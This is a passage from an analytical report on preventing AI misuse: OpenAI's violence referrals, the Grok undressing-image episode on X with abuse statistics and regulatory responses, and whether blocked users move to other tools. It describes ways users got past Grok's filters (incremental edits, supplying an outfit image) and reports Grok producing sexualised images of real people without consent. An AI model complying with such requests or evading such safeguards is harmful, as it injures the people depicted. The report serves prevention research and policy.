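No one can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Outsiders can't easily judge the reviewers' decision either, because OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history, according to British Columbia's attorney general (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California. The suit centres on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The attorney general has also asked the federal government to change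 the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. It said they helped disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many led to arrests. One referral from earlier in the year shows that police can find evidence OpenAI could not have seen. A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that cites USA Today. OpenAI told the FBI, and local officers visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of his harassment and threats. The man pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years' probation.

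The police in that case received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The lawyer for a Brazilian farmer arrested after another OpenAI tip complained of the same omission. Companies should hand over both sides of the conversation, because the replies may show that the user was writing fiction, or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

OpenAI has since added steps short of a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A pause at least lets the company see whether the user returns to the subject.

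OpenAI has also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The most useful figures would be how many referrals led the police to a real danger, how many led them to someone harmless, and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without being referred. OpenAI has not committed to publishing any of these.

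## What did the Grok image-editing episode show about design and outside pressure?

In the winter of 2025–26, the social network X had an abuse problem that came largely from how the product worked. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread.

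Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making such a picture used to take four steps. Someone had to find a suitable tool, get a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. In a crime script, each step is a chance to interrupt the abuse, but Grok on X reduced all four to a single reply.

### From launch to block

The table lists the company's actions alongside the outside pressure on it. Most of the dates come from a timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

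| Date | Outside pressure | The company |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | | X offers users a feature for altering photographs |
| 31 December | | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation | |
| 3 January | | Musk warns that users who make illegal content will face consequences |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X | |
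| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok | |
| 9 January | | X limits Grok's image tools to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | X announces a block that covers all users |

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated just over three million sexualised images, but its count included images of men and children and started two days earlier.

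The centre's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, because it is based on 101 images in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes them as at least 23,000 CSAM images. That overstates the finding, because the centre counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, and some of those images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM.

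### What the design made easy

Abusing the feature took almost no effort. AI Forensics found that users did not have to get around any safeguard, because plain requests worked. They didn't have to look for a photograph either, since X was full of them. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95.3% were replies. In nearly all of those replies, the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. (These figures include people who asked Grok ordinary questions, so they describe how people used the account rather than how often they abused it.)

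The feature also meant that users no longer made a separate decision to publish the picture. It appeared under the woman's own post, where she and her followers could see it, and that visibility is much of the reward for someone who wants to humiliate her.

Requests were public, so each one showed other users how to make their own. Cornish and Clarke list discouraging imitation among their measures against provocation, but X's design encouraged it. Musk's own bikini picture probably gave people both an example and an excuse, because it made the requests look like a joke that X's owner approved of. It is hard to say how much his posts contributed to the fourteenfold rise in images, because X had launched the editing feature only two days before.

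The scale of the abuse is good evidence that easier access leads to more of it. Dedicated undressing sites already existed, but at one point Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while the five leading sites averaged 79, according to Fortune (2026). Many of Grok's users had probably never looked for such a site.

### Abuse that continued after the block

Fontana and colleagues studied what was still happening on X after both restrictions. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected just over two million public conversations with Grok by checking its replies page at random times of day. X had earlier refused their request for official access to data. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of them.

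The researchers used an AI model, Qwen3.5, to read each conversation and compare the images. It flagged 2,643 conversations in which the user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to have supplied one. A researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with images. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they might have consented. Excluding these 57 lowers the share to 2.94%.

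The true share could be higher than either percentage, as the gap between them is not a margin of error. Three researchers checked the model's work by labelling 200 conversations, but the model had considered only 100 of them harmless. If one in every hundred of the roughly 47,400 conversations the model did not flag was a missed case, that would add 474 cases and bring the share to about 4%.

The 3% figure also doesn't measure how often Grok's safeguards failed, because the researchers included only requests that produced an image. X could have been stopping most abusive requests at that time, or very few.

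The nine most active of the 839 users were responsible for 309 of the 1,526 cases, or about a fifth. If X had suspended each user after their first case in the sample, and none had come back, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%. The rest would still have happened because most of the users appeared only once.

About 81% of the people targeted looked feminine, and most conversations targeted one person. The model classed 22.7% of targets as private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the model assigned the right public role only 52% of the time.

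### The fall in early January

AI Forensics has the best evidence that Grok's output changed. Of the 20,000 Grok images that Bouchaud collected from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%.

Both figures are shares of all the images by the Grok account in the sample, so the result does not mean that Grok fulfilled fewer than 10% of requests to undress someone. Among images that contained a person, the December share was 55%. AI Forensics doesn't give the size of its January sample, so readers can't calculate how precise the lower figure is.

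Conger and colleagues report that the paywall greatly reduced the total number of images, so the number showing people in minimal attire on X's public threads may have fallen by more than the percentages suggest. If the total had halved while the share fell from 53% to 10%, for example, the number of such images would have dropped by 91%.

These results do not show that abuse fell from 53% to 10% and then to 3%, because the studies counted different things. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, including people who had asked for a picture of themselves, while Fontana and colleagues counted requests to sexualise a real person that Grok had fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the restrictions, and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell.

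The fall that AI Forensics measured is probably real, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove what caused it. The craze may have faded on its own. People may also have stopped because of the bad publicity, feared prosecution, or moved to Grok's private app. The wider block is hard to credit for the whole fall, because the share had already fallen when X announced it on 14 January. X may have introduced part of the block before announcing it, or the paywall may have driven away the people who made most of these requests.

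X could have found out more about the effect of its restrictions. It said it was blocking users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such images are illegal. Researchers with access to X's records could compare those countries with others before and after the change, as Google's researchers did with its new search warning.

### A paywall compared with a content block

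The paywall restricted the feature to paying users but, unlike the block, left its capabilities unchanged. Verified users' share of Grok's image generations rose from 22% before the paywall to virtually all afterwards. AI Forensics concluded that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. That criticism is fair, because anyone willing to pay about $8 could still use Grok to undress a stranger in an image.

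A paywall has some preventive value. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit, points out in *Grok'd* that people who pay are easier to identify and find it harder to return after a ban. In terms of the 25 techniques, payment increases both effort and risk for abusers. But it increases the risk only if the company uses the identifying information. When Fontana and colleagues collected their data, X had already restricted the feature to subscribers, and a handful of users were still making dozens of these images each.

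The 14 January block was better targeted, because it applied to paying users and to the abusive act itself. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

CIR collected 1,625 requests made in a single hour on 7 January, of which 1,168 concerned women and 457 concerned men. It judged 98% of the requests about women and 66% of those about men to be sexualised. The requests about men more often aimed to ridicule. Because more than half of all the requests used similar or repeated wording, CIR had argued that X could quickly stem the abuse by blocking key phrases. But CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, so some similarity was guaranteed, and the sample cannot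 show what share of all requests to Grok were abusive.

The later data suggest that phrase filters are useful at first but become less so. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swimwear, while 60.4% involved making clothes more revealing in some other way. Users often made a series of small edits, or supplied a second picture showing an outfit, so that no single request looked abusive. Without data from before the block, it is unclear whether the block caused this pattern. A better safeguard would compare the original photograph with the edited picture before posting it, to check whether the edit had sexualised a real person.

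### What the app and website still allowed

Neither restriction covered the whole product. On the day of the paywall, Belanger (2026) reported in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* that people could still edit images without paying. The Grok app also remained free to use, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). CIR found that the Grok website required no login or payment, and that where it asked about age, users only had to tick a box. A CIR staff member used the site to add a bikini to a childhood picture of themselves.

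Grok still produced sexualised images after the wider block. Nine Reuters journalists uploaded photographs of themselves and asked for sexualised versions. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. In 31 of those cases the journalists had warned that the person in the photograph was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to humiliate that person. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) presents this as a test of when the chatbot would comply, and the requests were too few and too deliberately chosen to give a general rate. But Grok often complied even when told that the person did not consent, which is the clearest warning a safeguard could get.

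AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok outside the public threads and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. It doesn't explain how it selected the conversations, so they are weak evidence of typical use, but they do show that the capability still existed on 20 January.

Closing the public route was still worthwhile, because an image made privately does not appear under the victim's post and the user has to publish it separately. But once published, it can do as much damage, and X's restrictions had left the tool for making it in place.

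### Why X acted

X had a commercial reason to leave the feature alone. Its head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just recorded its highest engagement ever, although he didn't mention the images. Indicator counted at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth and features that Musk published or shared over the next two days. In his warning of 3 January, Musk had put the responsibility on users, an approach that relies on punishment to deter abuse and required no change to the product.

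Outside pressure is the most likely reason this changed. Ofcom had given X until 9 January to respond, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, and the paywall appeared that day. The wider block followed two national bans and Ofcom's formal investigation, and came on the same day as California's investigation. Besides demanding removals, India had ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

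The timing alone does not prove that legal pressure led to the block, because journalists, victims and campaigners were also pressing the company. The terms of the block are stronger evidence. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes X as saying that one part applied "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to limit that part according to local law.

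The effect of outside pressure is clearer in a smaller episode. During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that X changed the system immediately after Ofcom raised the matter. The change may have been quick because this was a specific fault that a regulator could describe and the company could fix.

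### Responsibility for crime-prone products

Criminologists had argued for this kind of pressure long before chatbots. In *Modifying Criminogenic Products* (2005), Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman argued that companies whose ordinary products make crime easier should take responsibility for changing them, and that governments may need to push them to do so. The economic reasoning is much like that for pollution. The company earns money from the product, while victims and the police bear the cost of the crime, so the company has too little reason to prevent it.

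Makers can't reasonably answer for every misuse of a general tool. The case for holding them responsible is strongest when the abuse is foreseeable, they control the feature and a modest change would make the offence much harder. The Grok episode met all three conditions. Fake nudes were a well-known problem, the same company owned the chatbot and the platform, and it was able to restrict the feature within days once it decided to.

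Britain's car-theft index put pressure on manufacturers without creating a new legal duty. In 1992 the Home Office began publishing a ranking of car models by how often thieves took them, relative to the number on the road. Manufacturers had resisted spending money on security that buyers couldn't see, and the index showed buyers which models were more vulnerable. Security improved over the following years, but insurers were also pressing for improvements and immobilisers became compulsory in 1998, so the index's effect is hard to isolate.

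A similar index for AI products could report how often each one produced a sexualised image of a real person in standard tests by outsiders. Car buyers don't want their cars stolen, so a bad ranking reduces the manufacturer's sales. That pressure would be weaker in a case like Grok's, because the women in the pictures were not the customers, and some of the customers wanted the pictures. A public ranking might even direct abusers to the product with the weakest safeguards. It would probably work better on advertisers, app stores and regulators, who have reasons to avoid a product with a bad record.

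### What the law requires

British law covered the social network X much better than the Grok chatbot. The Online Safety Act requires services on which users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate measures against it. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, although it could act if someone shared those images on X.

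Ofcom's investigation of X was still open in early December 2026, with no provisional finding. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Information Commissioner's Office opened a separate investigation in February into how X and xAI used personal data. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

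Other British measures target users and purpose-built tools. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create, or ask for, an intimate image of someone without their consent. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) describes government plans to ban undressing apps and to make it an offence to possess, supply or modify models made to generate CSAM. Neither plan directly addresses a general chatbot that will produce the same kinds of images on request.

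The legal defence that the government proposed in November 2025 for testing whether models can produce CSAM bears more directly on how such products are designed. It would cover AI developers as well as bodies such as the IWF, but would not oblige anyone to test models or fix the problems they find. A duty to test and fix models before release would be much closer to what Clarke and Newman had in mind.

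European Union law similarly treats platforms and AI products differently. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce risks from the design of its service, including those from integrating Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 and had apparently not reached a decision by 3 December. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. According to AI Forensics, the Act did not cover Grok's own website and apps.

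An EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. Faster enforcement might have been enough for the public images on X, but it would not have reached the standalone product, so there was a case for a rule that applies to the tool wherever people use it.

Australia has gone further towards regulating the AI product itself. An industry standard in force since December 2024 requires certain generative AI services to assess and reduce the risk that people will use them to make CSAM. Since March 2026, industry codes have also required AI companion services to keep sexual material from children, with age checks where necessary. These rules apply whether or not anyone shares what the AI produces on a social network.

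American law focuses on what happens after publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. California also requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against producing sexually explicit images for children, but that law was not written for public image editors. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people make sexual deepfakes, which found that a new American law had not suppressed the practice. The removal deadline starts only when the victim has found and reported the picture, and at its average rate in early January, Grok would have posted almost a million more images in the 48 hours after that.

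## Do blocked users simply go elsewhere?

After X restricted Grok's image editor, some of the people who had used it to undress strangers presumably turned to dedicated sites that already offered the same thing. No study of the episode tracked them. If most of the people who misused the editor switched, the restrictions protected far fewer women than the fall in Grok's output suggests. Many people assume that blocked crime always moves elsewhere. If it did, situational prevention would be largely pointless.

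### Forms of displacement

Criminologists usually distinguish five forms of displacement.

| What changes | Example with an AI product |
|---|---|
| Place | A user whom one character site has banned opens an account on another |
| Time | A scammer who reaches a daily message limit sends the rest the next morning |
| Target | A user who can't make fake nudes of a celebrity, because a filter recognises her face, uploads a photograph of a classmate |
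| Method | A user whose request for a threatening message fails asks for the same words as dialogue in a novel |
| Type of crime | A fraudster who can't get a chatbot to forge identity documents takes up romance scams |

Some researchers add a sixth form, in which a different offender takes the blocked one's place. If a platform bans a man who sells fake nudes, for example, a competitor may serve his customers.

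If a blocked user stays on the product and changes the time, target or method of abuse, the company's own records can reveal it. A user who moves to another service looks the same in those records as one who has given up.

Blocking users can still reduce harm when they go elsewhere. A man who can no longer get a realistic fake nude may settle for a crude one that fools nobody. But he may end up on a service with no safeguards and make something more harmful.

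### What reviews of offline crime found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention measures. The evaluations contained 572 observations, each a check for one form of displacement or of diffusion of benefits, where crime falls elsewhere too. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

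The 26% is the share of observations in which displacement appeared, not the share of crime that moved. Suppose four projects each prevent 100 burglaries, and in one of them 10 burglaries move to the next street. Displacement appears in 25% of the observations, but only 2.5% of the prevented burglaries moved. The figure could also understate the problem, since an observation counts once even if every burglary moved.

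For 13 of the evaluations, the researchers could estimate how much crime had moved to nearby areas. Where crime had moved, the increase in those areas was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

The overall result depends heavily on observations of whether crime moved from one place to another, which made up nearly half of the total. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports displacement in 23% of these and diffusion in 37%. In the other four categories combined, displacement was more common, at 28% against 17%. This matters for chatbots because changing a prompt or a tool is a change of method, and the review had only 49 observations of that kind.

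Johnson and colleagues updated the review in 2012 with a meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes from several studies instead of counting how many studies found an effect. They again found that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. But the two reviews share some authors and many studies, so the second is only partly independent of the first. Most of the studies looked for displacement only in neighbouring streets and for a short time, and few checked whether offenders had switched to another crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that displacement may go unnoticed when offenders move to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

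People who commit crime for money or to pay for drugs are more likely to look for another opportunity when they are blocked, while opportunistic offenders and those acting on emotion more often stop. In a 1984 study by Bennett and Wright, 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another target if something prevented them from committing an offence. By this reasoning, a professional scammer will probably look for an alternative if a chatbot refuses, while someone who asks for a fake nude on a whim may give up.

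### Calculating how much abuse moved

The 13 evaluations were compared using the weighted displacement quotient, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced in 2003. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, give the formula:

quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the number of offences where the measure applies, B is the number where offenders would most likely go instead, and C is the number in a comparison area that the measure should not affect. The 0 means before the measure and the 1 means after it. Dividing by C adjusts for changes that affect crime everywhere.

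Suppose a company adds a safeguard to its image editor. Cases of abuse on the editor fall from 1,000 to 600, while cases on a rival product rise from 500 to 600 and cases on a comparison service stay at 10,000.

- Change on the rival: 600/10,000 − 500/10,000 = 0.01
- Change on the editor: 600/10,000 − 1,000/10,000 = −0.04
- Quotient: 0.01 ÷ −0.04 = −0.25

The rival gained a quarter as many cases as the editor lost, so displacement offset only part of the editor's reduction, and there were 300 fewer cases overall. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement had offset the whole reduction, and a quotient below −1 would mean that the safeguard had increased abuse overall. A positive quotient would mean that abuse had declined on the rival too. These interpretations apply only if abuse declined on the changed product.

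The result can change completely with the choice of substitute and comparison.

| Change to the example | Quotient | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | A quarter of the gain is lost |
| The comparison rises from 10,000 to 12,000 | 0 | The rival's increase only matches general growth |
| Researchers also count an open-weight model, on which abuse rises from 200 to 500 | −1 | There is no net gain |

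General growth makes it hard to measure whether blocked users go elsewhere, a serious problem for AI products because the number of people using them changes so quickly. Leaving out a product that blocked users switch to is worse, because it makes a safeguard look more effective than it is.

Ratcliffe and Breen warn police analysts against simply drawing a ring of equal width around the study area, since offenders may not cross a river, a busy road or a gang boundary. A ring that is too big also includes crime unrelated to displacement. Researchers who study chatbots would have to choose which substitute products to examine based on what users know about and what the products can do. A rival image editor that people have heard of would count as "near", while a text-only model would not.

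### When the substitute is one click away

Offline, an offender who moves to another place needs more time and faces more risk because he doesn't know the area. As a result, the less familiar an alternative is, the less likely he is to use it, a pattern criminologists call "familiarity decay." On the internet, an offender can use a search engine to find an alternative in seconds.

The best evidence on what blocked users do next comes from studies of laws that require pornography sites to check ages. Most people in these studies were adults looking for lawful material, so the results are about switching between websites, not about crime.

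#### American states

Since 2023, 25 American states have passed such laws. Pornhub closed its site to everyone in most of these states, while its two largest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American adults to compare states where Pornhub had closed with states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to 8 weeks after.

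For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites:

- about 50 had been on sites that never restricted access
- 30 continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs that hid the user's location
- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones
- 10 stopped

The first 50 hours are a gap in coverage, like the older British cars without steering locks. They don't count as displacement because nothing had blocked them. Of the 50 hours that the restrictions did affect, people kept up 40, or 80%.

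The restricted sites lost 20 hours and the others gained 10. These estimates already allow for trends in other states, so they correspond to a displacement quotient of about −0.5. The quotient excludes the most common way around the laws, which was using a VPN. VPN users stayed on the same sites, so their 30 hours reduce the laws' direct effect without counting as displacement. Anyone who reports a quotient for a chatbot should therefore also report how much abuse continued on the chatbot itself.

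People who switched sites went almost entirely to XVideos and XNXX. The researchers had data on visits to more than 200,000 other pornography sites but found no meaningful movement to them. Familiarity therefore seems to matter even when every site is equally easy to open. If chatbot users behave the same way, a well-known rival with weak safeguards will attract far more of them than an obscure service.

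Brown and colleagues could not observe VPN use, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on blocked sites. Their records also omit private browsing windows, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. The panel included no one under 18, the group the laws were meant to protect. Young adults cut back less than people aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also cut back less. But viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without, which suggests the opposite.

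Search data show a similar pattern. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found that three months after the laws passed, Google searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. These percentages have different baselines, so they cannot be subtracted from one another, and someone who searches for a VPN may never use one. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found that VPN searches rose 47% in the week that states introduced the checks and stayed higher for about 20 weeks.

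#### Britain

Britain began requiring effective age checks for pornography in July 2025. The Independent reported that the number of daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August. By November it had fallen to 900,000, according to BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government. This suggests that many of the new users, but not all, stopped using VPNs within months.

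A survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 found that 53% had at some time chosen a website, app or game to avoid an age check, while 7% used a VPN to reach age-restricted services. Among children, switching services seems to be much more common than hiding their location. The 53% includes children who were avoiding a simple request for a date of birth, so it is weak evidence of how many would look for a substitute after failing a strict check.

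Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) includes traffic estimates for 58 pornography sites. Visits to sites that introduced checks fell sharply, while average visits to sites without checks stayed broadly stable. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. The estimates are evidence against complete displacement, but they may miss people using VPNs, and some visitors may have moved to sites outside the sample.

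Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14. In one month, 8% of them visited a pornography site, and half of these children visited only sites with age checks. Five children visited pornography sites both before and after the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the first period and 25 sites in the second. Five children are too few to support a general estimate, but a company that tracked only its own traffic would have missed this move to other sites, and Pornhub would have counted the boy as a success.

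Ofcom concluded that age checks work on individual services "but not yet at an overall sector level", because users move to sites without them. The problem may be growing, since the number of sites in the top 100 with age checks has fallen steadily since January 2026 as sites without checks gain visitors.

A regulator can reduce displacement by acting on the services that blocked users switch to. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 pornography services, and 73% of those services have since added checks or blocked British users. Search engines could help too, because 62% of the children who visited pornography sites had at least once used a search engine immediately beforehand.

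Displacement online was partial, as it usually is offline, but much of the blocked activity continued. Fear of the law may reduce displacement. When Google blocked searches for CSAM, such searches did not rise on Yandex, although people may have gone to places nobody was measuring.

### Substitutes for a guarded chatbot

Someone whom a well-guarded chatbot refuses has three main AI alternatives. The table gives a rough idea of what each requires.

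| Substitute | Skill | Cost | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less guarded commercial model | Almost none | Free, or a small subscription | The company may keep records and report him |
| An open-weight model on his own computer | Some, though less each year | A powerful enough computer, but no fee for each use | No company is watching, but he may have to run files from strangers |
| A service built for abuse | Almost none | Often a payment | An anonymous operator may cheat or blackmail him |

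For a casual user, the obvious substitute is another commercial chatbot, which he has probably heard of and can open in a minute. Refusal rates vary so much between companies that he may not have to try many before one complies. But companies with weaker safeguards have offices, payment providers and app store listings, so regulators can put pressure on them, as they did on X.

#### Open-weight models

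Committed offenders seem to prefer open-source models, which are still "the tool of choice" for people who make CSAM with AI, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). Members of some dark web forums warn one another against cloud-based models because the company whose servers run them might trace users. Some forums ban members who try to make CSAM with cloud-based models.

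This shows that monitoring can drive offenders away from hosted products, perhaps even from those that monitor badly, which would be a diffusion of benefits. But the same people still make the material. The evidence also comes from forums whose members care strongly about anonymity. It can't show how many people asked an ordinary chatbot, were refused and gave up, because they would have had no reason to join a forum.

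Open-weight models once took considerable skill to use. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that a single application can now do what once required several tools, and that people share ready-made altered models. Its analysts found 202 such models on one forum in December 2025. But skilled creators still have a market for their work, so skill remains an obstacle for some offenders.

An image generator can run on a good home computer, but the most capable open-weight language models are much too large for one. Scammers who want such a model have to rent servers or use a company that runs it for customers, and that company could monitor them. But they can run a smaller model themselves, and the AI Security Institute's study suggests that even a small one with its safeguards removed would be useful to them.

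The foundation also cites an estimate that open models lag several months behind commercial ones, and that the gap is narrowing. When a company withholds a new ability from its hosted model, the benefit may last only until an open model has it too. That delay can still be useful if banks, schools or the police use it to prepare.

#### Services built for abuse

Users need no skill or effort to get round safeguards on some services, because the operators want the abuse. *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (Hardy, 2025) describes a site whose chatbot characters let users act out sexual scenarios with children. Between 1 June and 7 August 2025, the foundation's analysts confirmed 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM there. The number of reports doesn't show how many people used the site or whether another company had refused them first.

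The Internet Watch Foundation says such chatbots are also on the ordinary web, and that some "one-stop" services combine sexual conversation with a simulated child, image generation and advice on grooming. For someone with no technical ability, these services are a closer substitute for a guarded chatbot than an open-weight model is. Chatbot developers can do little about these sites, but hosting companies, search engines, payment firms and the police can act against them.

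Nobody knows how widely these substitutes are used. In 2025 the foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. But it can't see what people keep on their own devices or exchange in encrypted messages, and its analysts label an image as AI-generated only if the source or the file's metadata indicates it. Abuse could therefore increase elsewhere without being detected, even if it fell on every major chatbot.

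### Does leakage defeat the safeguards?

Pessimists argue that blocked users need only one usable substitute. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a skilled offender can package it for thousands of unskilled ones. Displacement may even be harmful, because a company that hosts a model can report a user to the police, but not for what he does with a model on his own computer. If a few committed people cause most of the harm, and they are the ones who move, safeguards mainly inconvenience everyone else.

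Optimists reply that most people are not so persistent. If Grok's ease of use attracted many people who had never looked for an undressing site, many of them should stop once Grok no longer makes undressing images easy to create. In the American pornography study, a fifth of the restricted viewing stopped even though people had a free and familiar alternative.

The disagreement is partly about how harm is distributed. Suppose that of 1,000 people who make fake nudes, 900 are casual users and 100 are committed. A safeguard stops half of the casual users, who would have made one image each, but only 5% of the committed ones.

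| Images per committed user | Total without the safeguard | Prevented | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,100 | 460 | 42% |
| 20 | 2,900 | 550 | 19% |

The safeguard stops the same people in both cases, but it prevents a much smaller share of the harm when committed users are very active. Fontana and colleagues' data on Grok look more like the first row. Most of the abusive users appeared only once in the sample, although a few were very active, so the optimists are probably right about that kind of abuse.

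The argument that safeguards deter abuse is weaker for organised fraud. Scammers work for money, can spread the cost of setting up an open-weight model over many victims, and have staff who can do the work by hand if necessary. The argument that blocked users go elsewhere is strongest for the forum members whom the Internet Watch Foundation observes, because they had already moved to tools that hosted providers don't control. Safeguards on hosted products may still prevent other people from starting, but the foundation's evidence can't show whether they do.

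Neither argument justifies leaving a dangerous feature open so that the company can watch who uses it. When the feature itself does the harm, as Grok's did, the company would be allowing people to be harmed for only a chance of arrests.

### Which data would decide the question?

No company can measure displacement alone. Pornhub's evaluators could not tell whether people who saw the reThink chatbot went on to search elsewhere, and a chatbot company has the same problem after a refusal. The most useful evidence would combine four kinds of data:

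- **Abuse on several services.** The changed product and its main rivals would count the same thing in the same way, such as confirmed sexualised images of real people, before and after the change. They would report totals as well as refusal rates.
- **What refused users do next.** An independent body could match scrambled phone numbers or email addresses across companies and publish only totals. A panel of volunteers who agree to have their browsing recorded would avoid the need to match accounts.
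- **Use of open-weight models.** Sites that distribute altered models could report downloads, and companies that run open models for customers could report detected abuse.
- **Harm to victims.** Helplines, schools and the police could record which tool an offender used, when they know it.

The companies should also stagger the change across countries or regions in random order. Researchers could then compare places with and without the safeguard at the same time, which would account for the rapid growth in AI use better than a single comparison service could. They should follow the results for at least a year, rather than stopping after eight weeks as the American pornography study did, because people may take time to learn about substitutes.

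If rival products gained nearly as many abuse cases as the changed product lost, and victims reported as much abuse as before, the safeguard would have failed because users moved elsewhere. If rivals gained few cases and victims reported less abuse, the safeguard would have worked. The result may well differ between people who had one request refused and people who had dozens refused, so the companies should report the two groups separately.

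Ofcom has already done something similar for pornography. It used its legal powers to demand data from companies, then combined that data with traffic estimates and records from children's devices. A regulator with powers over chatbots could do the same without waiting for rival companies to cooperate. It still could not see what people do with models on their own computers, so victims' reports would matter most for tracking that substitute.

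## What do these safeguards cost legitimate users?

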